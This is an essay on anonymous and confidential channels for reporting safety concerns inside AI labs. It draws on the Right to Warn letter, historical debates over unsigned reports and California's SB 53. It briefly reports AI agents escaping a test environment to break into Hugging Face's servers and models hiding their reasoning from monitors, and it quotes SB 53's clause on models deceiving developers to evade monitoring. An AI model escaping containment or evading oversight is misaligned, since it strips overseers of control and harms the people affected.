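# Confidential channels for safety concerns inside AI labs, and how to keep reports verifiable

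## Safety concerns in AI labs and the problem of checking anonymous reports

A confidential reporting channel lets someone inside an organisation tell a board, a regulator or an outside body about a problem without everyone else learning who reported it. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are a recent and difficult setting for such channels. Their staff see the models before the public does, along with the safety tests, the disagreements over those tests and the decisions to release, while outsiders see what the company publishes. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may therefore know something that no regulator knows, but may also expect to lose a job, or a great deal of money in shares, for reporting it.

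Hiding the reporter's name eases the reporter's fear but makes the report harder for the recipient to check. An unsigned message could come from the engineer who ran the test, but it could also come from a competitor or from a colleague with a grudge who only half understood a meeting.

Strictly speaking, a report is anonymous when its recipient does not know who made it, though people use the word loosely. A report is confidential when the recipient knows who made it and promises not to tell others. Someone who reports pseudonymously uses the same false name each time, so the recipient can link their messages without knowing who they are. The same report can be confidential to one reader and anonymous to another. If a source gives a journalist her name on condition that the newspaper does not print it, her report is confidential to the journalist but anonymous to the newspaper's readers.

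A misconduct report is an allegation that someone broke a law or a company rule, while a safety concern is a report that a model or a decision is dangerous, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model with a safety document that describes a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether the model could help somebody do grave harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks. An employee then sends a message saying that the company ran this test on an earlier version of the model than the one it released, and attaches a screenshot of an internal test log. Whether this is a misconduct report depends on the company's safety framework, its published rules for managing severe risks (such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework). If the company promised in its framework to test the version it releases, the employee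 is alleging a broken rule. If not, perhaps nobody broke a rule, and the employee is worried that the public is relying on results for a different model. The employee may not know whether the company made that promise.

### What there is to verify

A demand that reports be "verifiable" combines three separate questions: whether the author is an insider, whether the document is authentic (in this case, a true picture of the company's log), and whether the claim is true.

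A cryptographic proof of membership can show the recipient that the message's author works at the company without revealing who the author is. This rules out the competitor. But a job at the company is at best weak evidence of access to the log, since the author may work in sales and have heard about the test over lunch. The author may also have misread a version label or edited the screenshot.

Even if the screenshot is authentic and the log does show the earlier version, the employee's conclusion may be wrong. The evaluation team may have repeated the test on the final version a week later and recorded the result somewhere else. An authentic document also doesn't prove that its sender is an insider, because an intruder could have stolen it.

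The claim can be true even if the author is an outsider and the document is fake. Someone who compared the dates in the company's public documents might correctly guess that the test came too early, then forge a log to get attention. A recipient who spotted the forgery and discarded the message would miss a real fault.

The factual claim could be settled by corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the reporter. Here that source is the company's complete test records, if someone independent of the evaluation team can get access to them. Even with the records, it would remain unclear how dangerous the released model is, because further training may have changed what it can do or may have changed little beyond its tone. Engineers looking at the same records can disagree about this in good faith.

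### From exit agreements to the "Right to Warn" letter

The public argument about reporting from inside AI labs began with an exit agreement that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign until May 2024. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, those who signed could never publicly criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

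Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused to sign the exit agreement. He confirmed this on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2024 and wrote that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put it at roughly $1.7 million to $2 million. Six days later, Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the clawback terms, but Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from it, except where the obligation was mutual.

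Few reports from inside an AI lab have been as easy to verify as this one. Kokotajlo was known to have worked at OpenAI, Vox had documents, and OpenAI conceded that the clause existed when it promised to remove it. But the facts had stayed hidden for years because the people who knew them had signed agreements not to mention them. The facts became public only when one person risked a large amount of money and used his own name.

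*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a letter published on 4 June, argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about the capabilities of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. It said that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did little to help, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks described in the letter were not yet regulated.

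They asked companies to accept four principles:

- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism through vested benefits;
- to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise;
- to support a culture of open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
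- not to retaliate against people who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed.

Retaliation here means harm done to someone for having reported, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. In the fourth principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it before going public. Until then, they say, staff should remain free to go public. A company that wants its employees to keep concerns internal therefore has a reason to build a channel they will trust.

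Thirteen people signed the letter, seven by name and six as "Anonymous". Of the seven named signatories, five had left OpenAI, one had left Google DeepMind, and one, Neel Nanda, still worked at Google DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, four of them current employees and two former. No current OpenAI employee signed by name, which fits what the signatories wrote about fear of retaliation, though thirteen people who chose to sign a letter are not a representative sample. Readers of the letter are in the same position as someone who receives an anonymous report. When an unnamed signatory is listed as "currently OpenAI", the only support the letter gives for that claim is the implied word of the seven people who gave their names.

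### Two meanings of "verifiably anonymous"

The signatories did not define "verifiably anonymous process". It may mean that employees can check that their identity is hidden, without having to take the company's word that nobody will trace the message, or that recipients can check that an anonymous reporter is genuine.

A channel can easily satisfy one meaning and fail the other. If anyone can reach a web form through software that conceals the sender's address, a careful employee can be confident that she is well hidden, but the recipient can't tell whether she works at the company. If the form is behind the company's login page, the recipient knows that the message came through a staff account, but the employee knows that the company may have recorded which one.

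Saunders, one of the signatories, later published a commentary on the principles, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He does not explain the word "verifiably", but his reasons mostly concern the reporter's interests. He wants anonymity to protect employees from retaliation. His example of a bad channel is a telephone line to a single board member who can tell who the employee is and can keep embarrassing concerns quiet. In his example of a good channel, the report goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if the matter is relevant to it, and to a technically qualified person in a government body without regulatory power, so that at least one recipient can judge it without a conflict of interest. This proposal helps with assessing the claim but not with establishing who sent it.

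Other parts of the commentary also need the second meaning. Saunders hopes that the independent organisation would have the standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received "a number of confidential concerns" and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. To say that honestly, the organisation would have to know that the messages came from employees, and that one person had not sent them all. He also imagines an employee who uses the submission form to send in trade secrets unconnected with any concern, hoping that they will leak. A check on membership would not stop that message, because the sender is an employee.

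OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the letter partly by pointing to a 24-hour integrity line for anonymous reports, which AIWI notes had opened about two months earlier. Such a hotline is anonymous if its operator keeps its promise, but whether it is verifiably anonymous, in the first sense, depends on what an employee can find out about it before calling. Some of the letter's other demands have since entered law and company policy, including California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, but the second principle remains ambiguous for anyone trying to build the process it describes.

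### Signed and unsigned warnings in autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". In an interview the next day, reported in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months, had left two months before his equity would have vested, and still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. This is a safety concern that involves no misconduct, so a channel that accepted only reports of broken rules would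 have excluded it.

Because Coxon signed his name, readers could check that he had worked at both companies and consider what he stood to gain. The equity he forfeited counts in his favour, and his OpenAI holding is at least relevant. Colleagues could also respond to him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. These details help readers judge the source, but they don't show that his forecast that AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade is right.

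His posts prompted a burst of discussion inside the companies. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. A dozen employees across the labs described discussions in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some staff were pressing executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Several people also spoke publicly while still employed, including Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind. In June 2024, by contrast, no current OpenAI employee had signed the letter by name.

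On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it suspected of leaking details of its model designs. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to an outside researcher to disappear, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, they wrote that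 the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described but did not say what it was, so outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. The effect on other staff may be the same either way. An employee who cannot tell what three colleagues lost their jobs for has reason to avoid anything like it, including conversations the company would have permitted.

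The next large disclosure, in November, was anonymous. More than two dozen people told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies' internal models could be released safely, and that some of those models hid their reasoning from human monitors. Mills describes her sources as familiar with the internal debates and says some were outside the two companies. Readers cannot tell how many sources had watched the tests and how many were repeating what they had heard, so they have to trust the journalist to have distinguished between them. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. His wish is reasonable, but the employees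 would have to give up the protection of anonymity to grant it.

Some advocates would like more staff to object openly. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants them to do so "loudly and clearly", partly on the ground that companies fear losing the people they need to hire and keep. Open objection does put more of that pressure on a company than a sealed report to a board member, by a wide margin. But only people who can bear the consequences can object openly, and some of those with the most direct knowledge of a test may not be among them.

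Designers of a channel for these people must trade protection against credibility, because many of the details that make a report believable also help to identify who wrote it. If the employee in the invented case writes only that the company tested the wrong version, several hundred colleagues might have sent the message. If she adds that she watched the test start, perhaps eight could have. If she includes the screenshot, comparing it with the record of who opened the log may leave two. A report's anonymity set is the group of people who could have written it, given everything its recipient knows, and each detail she adds to persuade the recipient is liable to shrink that group.

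How much anonymity weakens a report depends on the claim. A recipient who can get the company's test records can check which version it tested and hardly needs to know who raised the matter. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. There is no log to check that claim against, so its credibility depends almost entirely on who is making it, how closely they have seen those executives at work, and how many of them there are.

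## Whether to accept unsigned reports: the historical arguments

Anyone who sets up a reporting channel has to decide early on whether it will accept unsigned reports. Emperors, printers and courts faced much the same decision and disagreed about it. Defenders of anonymity usually had political pamphlets in mind, while critics were usually thinking of accusations against particular people.

### Unsigned pamphlets and the Supreme Court

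Political writers in eighteenth-century Britain and America often concealed their identities with pseudonyms, many of them Roman. In London in the 1720s, John Trenchard and Thomas Gordon wrote against corruption and arbitrary power in Cato's Letters, named after the senator who opposed Julius Caesar. Around 1770 a writer calling himself Junius attacked the British government in letters that colonial newspapers widely reprinted, and historians still do not know for certain who he was. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay used the name "Publius" for the Federalist Papers, their essays of 1787 and 1788 supporting the proposed US Constitution. The Constitution's opponents, the Anti-Federalists, answered as "Brutus", "Centinel" and "Cato".

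Two American cases turned this habit into a legal argument. *Talley v. California* (1960) concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the name and address of the people who produced and distributed it. Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of shops whose suppliers refused equal employment to black, Mexican and Asian workers. The leaflets gave an organisation's name, a box number and a telephone number, but no person's name, and a city court fined him $10. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down by six votes to three.

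Justice Hugo Black's reasons were mostly historical. The English authorities had whipped John Lilburne for refusing to answer questions about the secret distribution of books, and had sentenced two Puritan ministers, John Penry and John Udal, to death on charges of writing or publishing them. Black wrote that persecuted groups had been able to criticise oppression "either anonymously or not at all". He thought that Junius, who attacked the tax on the American colonists' tea in 1770, could hardly have done so under his own name. If Black is right, critics who are required to give their names will keep quiet. The six people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter as "Anonymous" might also have kept quiet under such a rule.

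The second case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others carried only the words "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Nobody suggested that anything in them was false, but Ohio banned unsigned campaign literature, and the state's elections commission fined her $100.

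Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, accepted that an author may hide her name because she fears retaliation or ostracism, or because she values her privacy. He added that an unpopular person may get a fairer hearing if readers don't know who she is, and law professors grade exams without names for a similar reason. Ohio had argued that voters need the name to judge the leaflet. Stevens replied that the name of a private citizen the reader doesn't know adds "little, if anything". He also quoted a New York court's remark that readers can see that a leaflet is unsigned and allow for it. As for fraud, Ohio already had detailed laws against false campaign statements that it could enforce directly. He left open whether a narrower demand for names might be lawful.

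Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist. He did not dispute that the founders often wrote anonymously, but he denied that a practice is a constitutional right because it is common. Nearly every state had a law like Ohio's. He wrote that anonymity "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability, which is ordinarily the very purpose of the anonymity". He argued that people who must sign are much less likely to lie, and less likely to publish innuendo too vague to punish. He pointed to campaign workers who had circulated material in their opponents' names, and expected more such tricks once nobody had to sign.

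Scalia would have exempted anyone who could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. McIntyre showed no sign of fearing any, since she had put her name on some of the leaflets and meant to put it on all of them. Justice Tom Clark had similarly objected that Talley offered no evidence that signing would harm him. Such an exemption works for an organisation that can describe in court what has happened to its members, but it works badly for one frightened employee, who would have to identify herself to somebody to prove that she needed anonymity.

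Both decisions limit what a government may punish, but neither requires anyone to print an unsigned text, believe it or act on it. Scalia noted that most newspapers refuse to publish anonymous letters, and nothing in the majority's reasoning would stop them from refusing. The head of an AI company's reporting channel could agree with Stevens's entire opinion and still delete unsigned messages unread. The cases help in deciding whether to accept unsigned reports mainly through the justices' reasoning, especially Black's point about speech that never reaches readers and Scalia's about lying.

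### Leaving a name with the printer

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority in *McIntyre* that Ohio should lose, but he thought the Court should ask what "freedom of the press" meant to the people who adopted the First Amendment, not how valuable anonymous writing is. His main evidence was a quarrel among printers in the autumn of 1787.

On 4 October an unsigned contributor to Boston's Independent Chronicle warned that agents of foreign enemies would fill the newspapers with objections to the proposed Constitution. He urged printers to turn away any author who "chooses to remain concealed". Benjamin Russell, who edited the Massachusetts Centinel and favoured the Constitution, at once announced that he would publish no Anti-Federalist essay unless its author left a name to be "handed to the publick, if required". The Massachusetts Gazette said it would do the same.

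Anti-Federalists from Rhode Island to Philadelphia protested. One, "Philadelphiensis", wrote that the liberty of the press in Boston was "now completely abolished". Both newspapers backed down. Russell printed several unsigned essays from each side to show that he was not suppressing anyone, and the Gazette refused requests for Anti-Federalist authors' names. Thomas concluded that both camps took press freedom to include the right to publish anonymously. Scalia found this evidence weak. He pointed out that no government had been involved, and that the Anti-Federalists had a good reason to object that was unrelated to anonymity itself, since Russell demanded names only from their side.

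Russell's rule matters for channel design because it gave writers an option between signing an essay and hiding their identity from everyone. The printer would know who the author was and could check that no foreign agent had written the essay, while readers would see only the false name. This was an early form of confidential authorship, but a weak one, because Russell promised to give the public the name if required. The Gazette offered real confidentiality only when it declined to hand over the name.

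Some printers had already kept such promises under government pressure. In 1735 the governor of New York could not discover who had written a series of attacks on him, so he prosecuted the printer, John Peter Zenger, who would not name the writers. A jury acquitted Zenger. In 1779 the upper house of New Jersey's legislature ordered Isaac Collins to identify "Cincinnatus", the author of a satire on the governor. Collins refused, saying that he would "betray the trust reposed in me" if he complied, and the lower house backed him. An author who leaves a name with somebody relies on that person to refuse, as Collins did, when a powerful institution demands it.

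Scalia's complaint about one-sidedness also applies to AI companies. If a company demands names from staff who criticise a release but circulates unsigned memos in favour of it, its employees will draw the same conclusion Philadelphiensis drew about Boston.

### Unsigned accusations in Rome and Venice

The classic rejection of unsigned reports comes from *Pliny on the Christians*, an exchange of letters between Pliny the Younger and the emperor Trajan about a criminal investigation. Pliny, the Roman governor of Pontus and Bithynia on the Black Sea coast from about AD 111, writes that he had been trying people denounced as Christians and executing those who refused three times to give up their faith. Then somebody published an unsigned document naming many people, and Pliny used it. He released those who denied ever having been Christians, once they had prayed to the gods, offered incense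 and wine to the emperor's image and cursed Christ. Others on the list said they had stopped being Christians, some of them twenty-five years earlier.

Trajan approved of most of this, but he ruled that anonymous accusations "ought to have no place in any prosecution". He said they set a dangerous precedent and were out of keeping with the spirit of the age, but did not elaborate. His reason may lie in Roman procedure. A regular trial required a formal written accusation from a volunteer who was prepared to support it, according to a note in Dickinson College Commentaries' *C. Plīnius Traiānō Imperātōrī*. Pliny was using a looser procedure in which the governor inquired on his own authority, so an accusation could reach him without an identified accuser. Nobody could question the accuser about how he knew, or what he had against the people he named.

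The list seems to have been partly right, partly out of date and, if those who denied everything were truthful, partly wrong. But everyone on it had to prove his innocence to an official who had already put people to death. Even an inquiry that clears the innocent can frighten them, and whoever wrote the list had started this one at no risk to himself.

Venice allowed unsigned accusations and tried to regulate them. The Republic set up wooden and later stone boxes, some carved as animal or grotesque faces, where anyone could drop a letter for the magistrates who dealt with a given offence. The historian Laura Amato traces the rules back to the fourteenth century in *The Obscure Party* and adds later decrees in *La lettera orba e la testimonianza contaminata nella Repubblica di Venezia* (2015). A *lettera orba*, or blind letter, is an unsigned one. Amato relies heavily on the historian Paolo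 Preto's archival work. The Council of Ten, which appears in these rules, was responsible for state security.

| Year | Rule for unsigned letters |
|---|---|
| 1387, confirmed in 1578 | Officials have letters that concern the state read to the heads of the Council of Ten. Letters about private persons go into the fire. |
| 1542 | Magistrates may accept a denunciation for blasphemy if it names three witnesses. The accuser may be one of the three. |
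| 1635 | The boxes for vote-trading and hired thugs have attracted false letters, so the Council accepts only letters strictly on those subjects and destroys others, except on matters of state or of extraordinary importance. |
| 1647 | A letter must concern something as grave as a matter of state, and the Council must ballot five times on the same day before treating it as one. |

Venice also accepted anonymous denunciations of people who held no public office. The decree of 1542 covered blasphemy, which anybody could commit. In August 1779, an unsigned letter found in a box called Giuseppe Cataldi, a former barber, the worst procurer in Venice and listed people who could testify to it. An official wrote at the bottom that the matter should be investigated. Popular accounts simplify this history. Dietz (2020), drawing on the historian Filippo de Vivo, writes in *Need to complain?* that Venetian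 law accepted anonymous denunciations only against public officials, which is close to the rule of 1387 but leaves out these later cases.

The Venetians repeatedly tightened their rules because they kept failing. "Matters of state" came to include sodomy, corruption, counterfeiting and prostitution, and the blasphemy magistrates used unsigned letters for many offences that the 1542 decree had not mentioned. The three witnesses were a weaker safeguard than they sound, since the letter's author chose them and could be one himself. In 1635 the health magistrates asked for the arrest of Pasqualin Maffei over a false denunciation of certain officials. Amato explains that Maffei had not written the letter but had got himself listed as one of its witnesses. By the middle of the century the blasphemy magistrates were opening their own inquiries, because they feared that secret denunciations would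 contaminate witnesses' testimony.

A successful denouncer in Venice could also earn money or even the right to have a banished person's sentence lifted, which attracted people who hoped for an easy profit. Modern rewards raise the same problem. A denouncer who lied faced a charge of calumny, but only if the authorities found out who he was. Scalia's worry about accountability applies well here, because the penalty deterred people who signed or hid their identity carelessly but did much less to deter a careful liar.

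By the eighteenth century, foreign visitors saw the boxes as a symbol of tyranny. Cesare Beccaria, the Milanese reformer of criminal law, objected that people cannot defend themselves against secret accusations, and he thought that only a weak and distrustful government would need them. Amato is more sympathetic, because Venice had no organised police and an unsigned letter was sometimes the only way to accuse a powerful man without fear of reprisal. Her articles show that both true and false letters arrived, but nobody seems to know in what proportion, so we cannot tell from them whether the boxes did more good than harm.

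### The forged letters of George Washington

A signed document can be dishonest, and the signature itself can be forged. In 1777 a London printer published a pamphlet of letters, supposedly written by George Washington the year before, that showed him privately doubting the war. An unnamed editor wrote that a British soldier had met Billy, Washington's enslaved servant, during the American retreat from Fort Lee, and had found the letters in a small trunk that Washington had left in Billy's care.

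Parts of this were true. Washington had fled Fort Lee in haste, and his personal servant was William Lee, known as Billy. *He was Billy, and the old servant of General Washington* (2020), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, notes that the forger knew enough about life at Mount Vernon, Washington's home, to have belonged to the family's circle in Virginia. Library catalogues tentatively name two loyalists, John Vardill and John Randolph, as the forgers. James Rivington, a loyalist printer in New York, reprinted the forgeries with a couple of genuine American letters.

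Washington's friends recognised the letters as fakes at once. GenealogyBank's *Revolutionary Fake News* quotes him telling one of them, Richard Henry Lee, in February 1778 that he had written "not one word" of a supposed letter to his wife. This did not help readers who had never met him, and who may have thought he would deny embarrassing letters even if they were real. A printer republished the collection in 1796, while Washington was president. The edition catalogued by Open Library has 303 pages. The forged letters fill about sixty, and apparently authentic documents fill most of the rest. Washington did not formally disown the forgeries until 3 March 1797, the day before he left office, when he wrote *Letter from George Washington to Timothy Pickering*. He said in it that the story of Billy's capture was a pretence.

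The letters bore a name, but the person who vouched for them did not give his. Readers had to take an unknown editor's word for how he had obtained them, and he had surrounded the false part of his story with details that anyone could confirm. A recipient of the screenshot in the invented case is in a similar position. If the message correctly names the evaluation team and the week of the test, that is some evidence that its author knows the company, but a hostile insider would know those things too. (Modern forgers of leaks use the same method.)

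### Argument and testimony

Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of anonymity comes from their different examples. A political essay is mostly argument, and a reader can weigh its reasons without knowing who wrote it. A denunciation is mostly testimony, in which somebody claims to have seen or heard something and asks to be believed. Stevens's comparison with unsigned examination papers works for argument because everything the professor has to judge is on the page. To judge testimony, a reader most needs to know whether the author was there and whether he is honest, which the text alone can't show.

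Most texts mix arguments that readers can judge for themselves with factual claims that they can't check. In 1784 William Livingston, the governor of New Jersey, wrote newspaper articles as "Scipio" criticising the legislature for failing to lower taxes. Readers could assess that criticism themselves. He also accused a state officer named Tucker of stealing or losing public money, and readers could not tell from the article whether that was true. Tucker demanded that Scipio give his real name. Livingston replied that a man in a free country should not have to send in a copy of the baptismal register before complaining in print. This is quite convincing as a defence of the tax argument, but it leaves a lot out as an answer to a man accused of theft.

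Anonymity can be a problem even when a text is pure argument. Hamilton, Madison and Jay wrote the Federalist Papers under the single name Publius. Hamilton and Madison had been delegates to the convention that wrote the Constitution, and all three men later held high office under it. Readers who took Publius for a disinterested citizen did not know they were reading two of the Constitution's makers. Their opponents also used pseudonyms. Historians believe that the Anti-Federalist "Cato" was George Clinton, the governor of New York, and that "Brutus" may have been Robert Yates, a judge who had walked out of the convention. An author's stake doesn't make an argument wrong, but a reader who knows about it can look harder for what the author has left out.

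Thomas found only two major contributions to the ratification debate that were signed with real names, one by George Mason and one by Luther Martin. Both men had attended the convention and refused to sign the Constitution, and Thomas suggests that they felt they owed their constituents an explanation. Martin was also giving testimony about the convention's closed sessions, and readers could easily have dismissed an unsigned account of them. These two cases fit the distinction, but they prove little.

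We can break the message in the invented case into parts in the same way. Suppose it reads: "You tested an earlier version of the model than the one you released. Training continued after the test, so the result may not hold for the released model. Your safety framework promises a test of the final version. The attached screenshot is from the internal log."

The second sentence contains an argument, which an engineer can assess without knowing who wrote it. Anyone can check the third sentence by reading the framework. The first and last sentences are testimony, and so is the claim that training continued. If the author invented them, the argument is still sound, but it no longer applies to anything this company did.

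A recipient who discards a whole message because it is unsigned loses a good argument along with some doubtful testimony. It is also a mistake to believe the whole message because the argument is impressive. A clear technical explanation shows that the writer understands testing, not that they have seen the log.

### What a lasting pseudonym adds

Publius and Junius were pseudonymous rather than simply anonymous. A reader who had followed Junius for a year could check a new letter against the old ones for contradictions and judge how often his facts held up. If Junius had published an obvious falsehood, readers would have trusted his next letter less, even though nobody could have punished the man behind the name. This risk to his reputation was a mild form of the accountability that Scalia thought anonymity destroys.

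A lasting pseudonym helps a reporting channel in the same way. Suppose the employee signs her messages "Cedar" and writes in March that the company will correct a particular figure in its safety document. If the company does so in April, her message about the test deserves more attention than a stranger's. The recipient can also write back and ask which team ran the test.

These names had a practical weakness in the eighteenth century because anybody could sign himself "Cato", and many people did. Venetian denouncers who wanted to claim a reward avoided this problem by cutting a piece from the paper before putting it in the box. They later proved that the letter was theirs by matching the piece to it. A modern channel can do the same with a password or a cryptographic key. A match proves only that the same person, or someone she gave the password or key to, has come back. It does not show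 that she works at the company.

A liar can also build a good record on purpose. Cedar might send five small, accurate reports in order to be believed about a sixth that is false. An author whose arguments have been right for a year may also have no special access to facts. And each further message makes it easier for a recipient to work out who the author is, if he wants to.

### Starting an inquiry without proving the case

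The rule that best fits this history is that an unsigned report can start an inquiry but is never sufficient proof. The Austrian penal code of 1803, later in force in Austrian-ruled Venice, came close to this rule. As Amato describes the code, a court could check the facts in an anonymous denunciation if they were precise enough to make the crime credible. It could proceed against someone only if the investigation confirmed facts that were themselves sufficient grounds. The code provided separately for confidential reports and gave them more force than anonymous ones. For lesser offences, a denouncer who came forward had to be known to the magistrate but could ask him to keep the name from others, with some exceptions.

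Trajan would have excluded unsigned accusations from prosecutions. His rule protects people who might be named, but it also discards every true report whose author is afraid to sign, and Black thought those were the reports that mattered. Venice often accepted unsigned reports too readily. Checking a report's contents before acting on it avoids the worst of both approaches, as long as the checker can confirm them without relying on the reporter. Maffei's career as a witness shows the danger of relying on the reporter for confirmation.

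In the invented case, a director who receives the message would ask for the company's test records. If they include a test of the final version, the matter can end without an anonymous accusation having harmed anyone. If they include only a test of the earlier version, the company has to act on its own records and no longer needs to know who wrote to the director. An unsigned message saying only that "the company cuts corners on safety" would give him nothing to check. Precision therefore matters more in an unsigned report than in a signed one, which makes reporting harder for employees whom precise details would identify.

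The strongest objection is that this rule comes from courts that were deciding whether to punish someone. Waiting for proof makes sense there, because a wrong conviction does grave harm and a suspected procurer would usually still be in Venice a month later. A safety concern may call for a precaution rather than a punishment. If a report arrives the day before a model's release and the inquiry takes three weeks, a director who waits for confirmation has in effect decided to release the model. The objection is stronger when the company controls the records, because it can then slow the inquiry.

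One reply is that the rule limits what a recipient may conclude but still lets him take precautions. Repeating the test on the final version is a sensible way to investigate and punishes nobody, and postponing the release for two days to do so may also be reasonable. But if any sufficiently detailed unsigned message can delay a release, a competitor or an angry employee can write one to cause a delay, and a long delay can be very expensive. The recipient has to decide in advance how large a precaution an unconfirmed message can justify. Roman and Venetian practice offers little guidance on that, and the answer probably depends on how bad the feared harm is and how quickly someone can check.

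## Deciding who may report and about what: the legal minimum

A channel that accepts unsigned reports still needs rules about who may send them and what they may cover. For the large American AI companies, the legal minimum comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Part of it requires the largest companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model they release. Another part, section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, protects some employees who report dangers or breaches of those requirements, and makes the same companies run an anonymous internal channel.

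### Which companies need a channel

The law applies to every "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. No frontier developer may retaliate against the employees whom section 1107.1 protects. Only a "large frontier developer" also has to provide the anonymous channel. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

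LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, found only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. That list is now too short. Anthropic, Google and Meta each earned far more than $500 million in 2025, and xAI's affiliates now include SpaceX, so all four meet the law's revenue threshold. Companies seldom disclose the computing power behind their models, but the newest models from these four very probably exceed the law's limit. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently expects the law to apply to it. Someone designing a channel for OpenAI or any of these four should assume that the company is a large frontier developer.

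The Legislature required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can tell if the law covers a company.

### Covered employees and catastrophic risks

Section 1107.1 protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

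- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this leads to injury, death or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

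LawAI points out that this definition could cover many people or very few. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a court that reads the definition broadly could include a large share of a lab's staff. A stricter court could include only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, employees in borderline roles can't be sure whether they are covered.

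A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's safety duties or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that stems from a catastrophic risk. Reports of such a danger are covered even if no one has broken a rule. This was new in California, whose general whistleblower law protects only reports of violations. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

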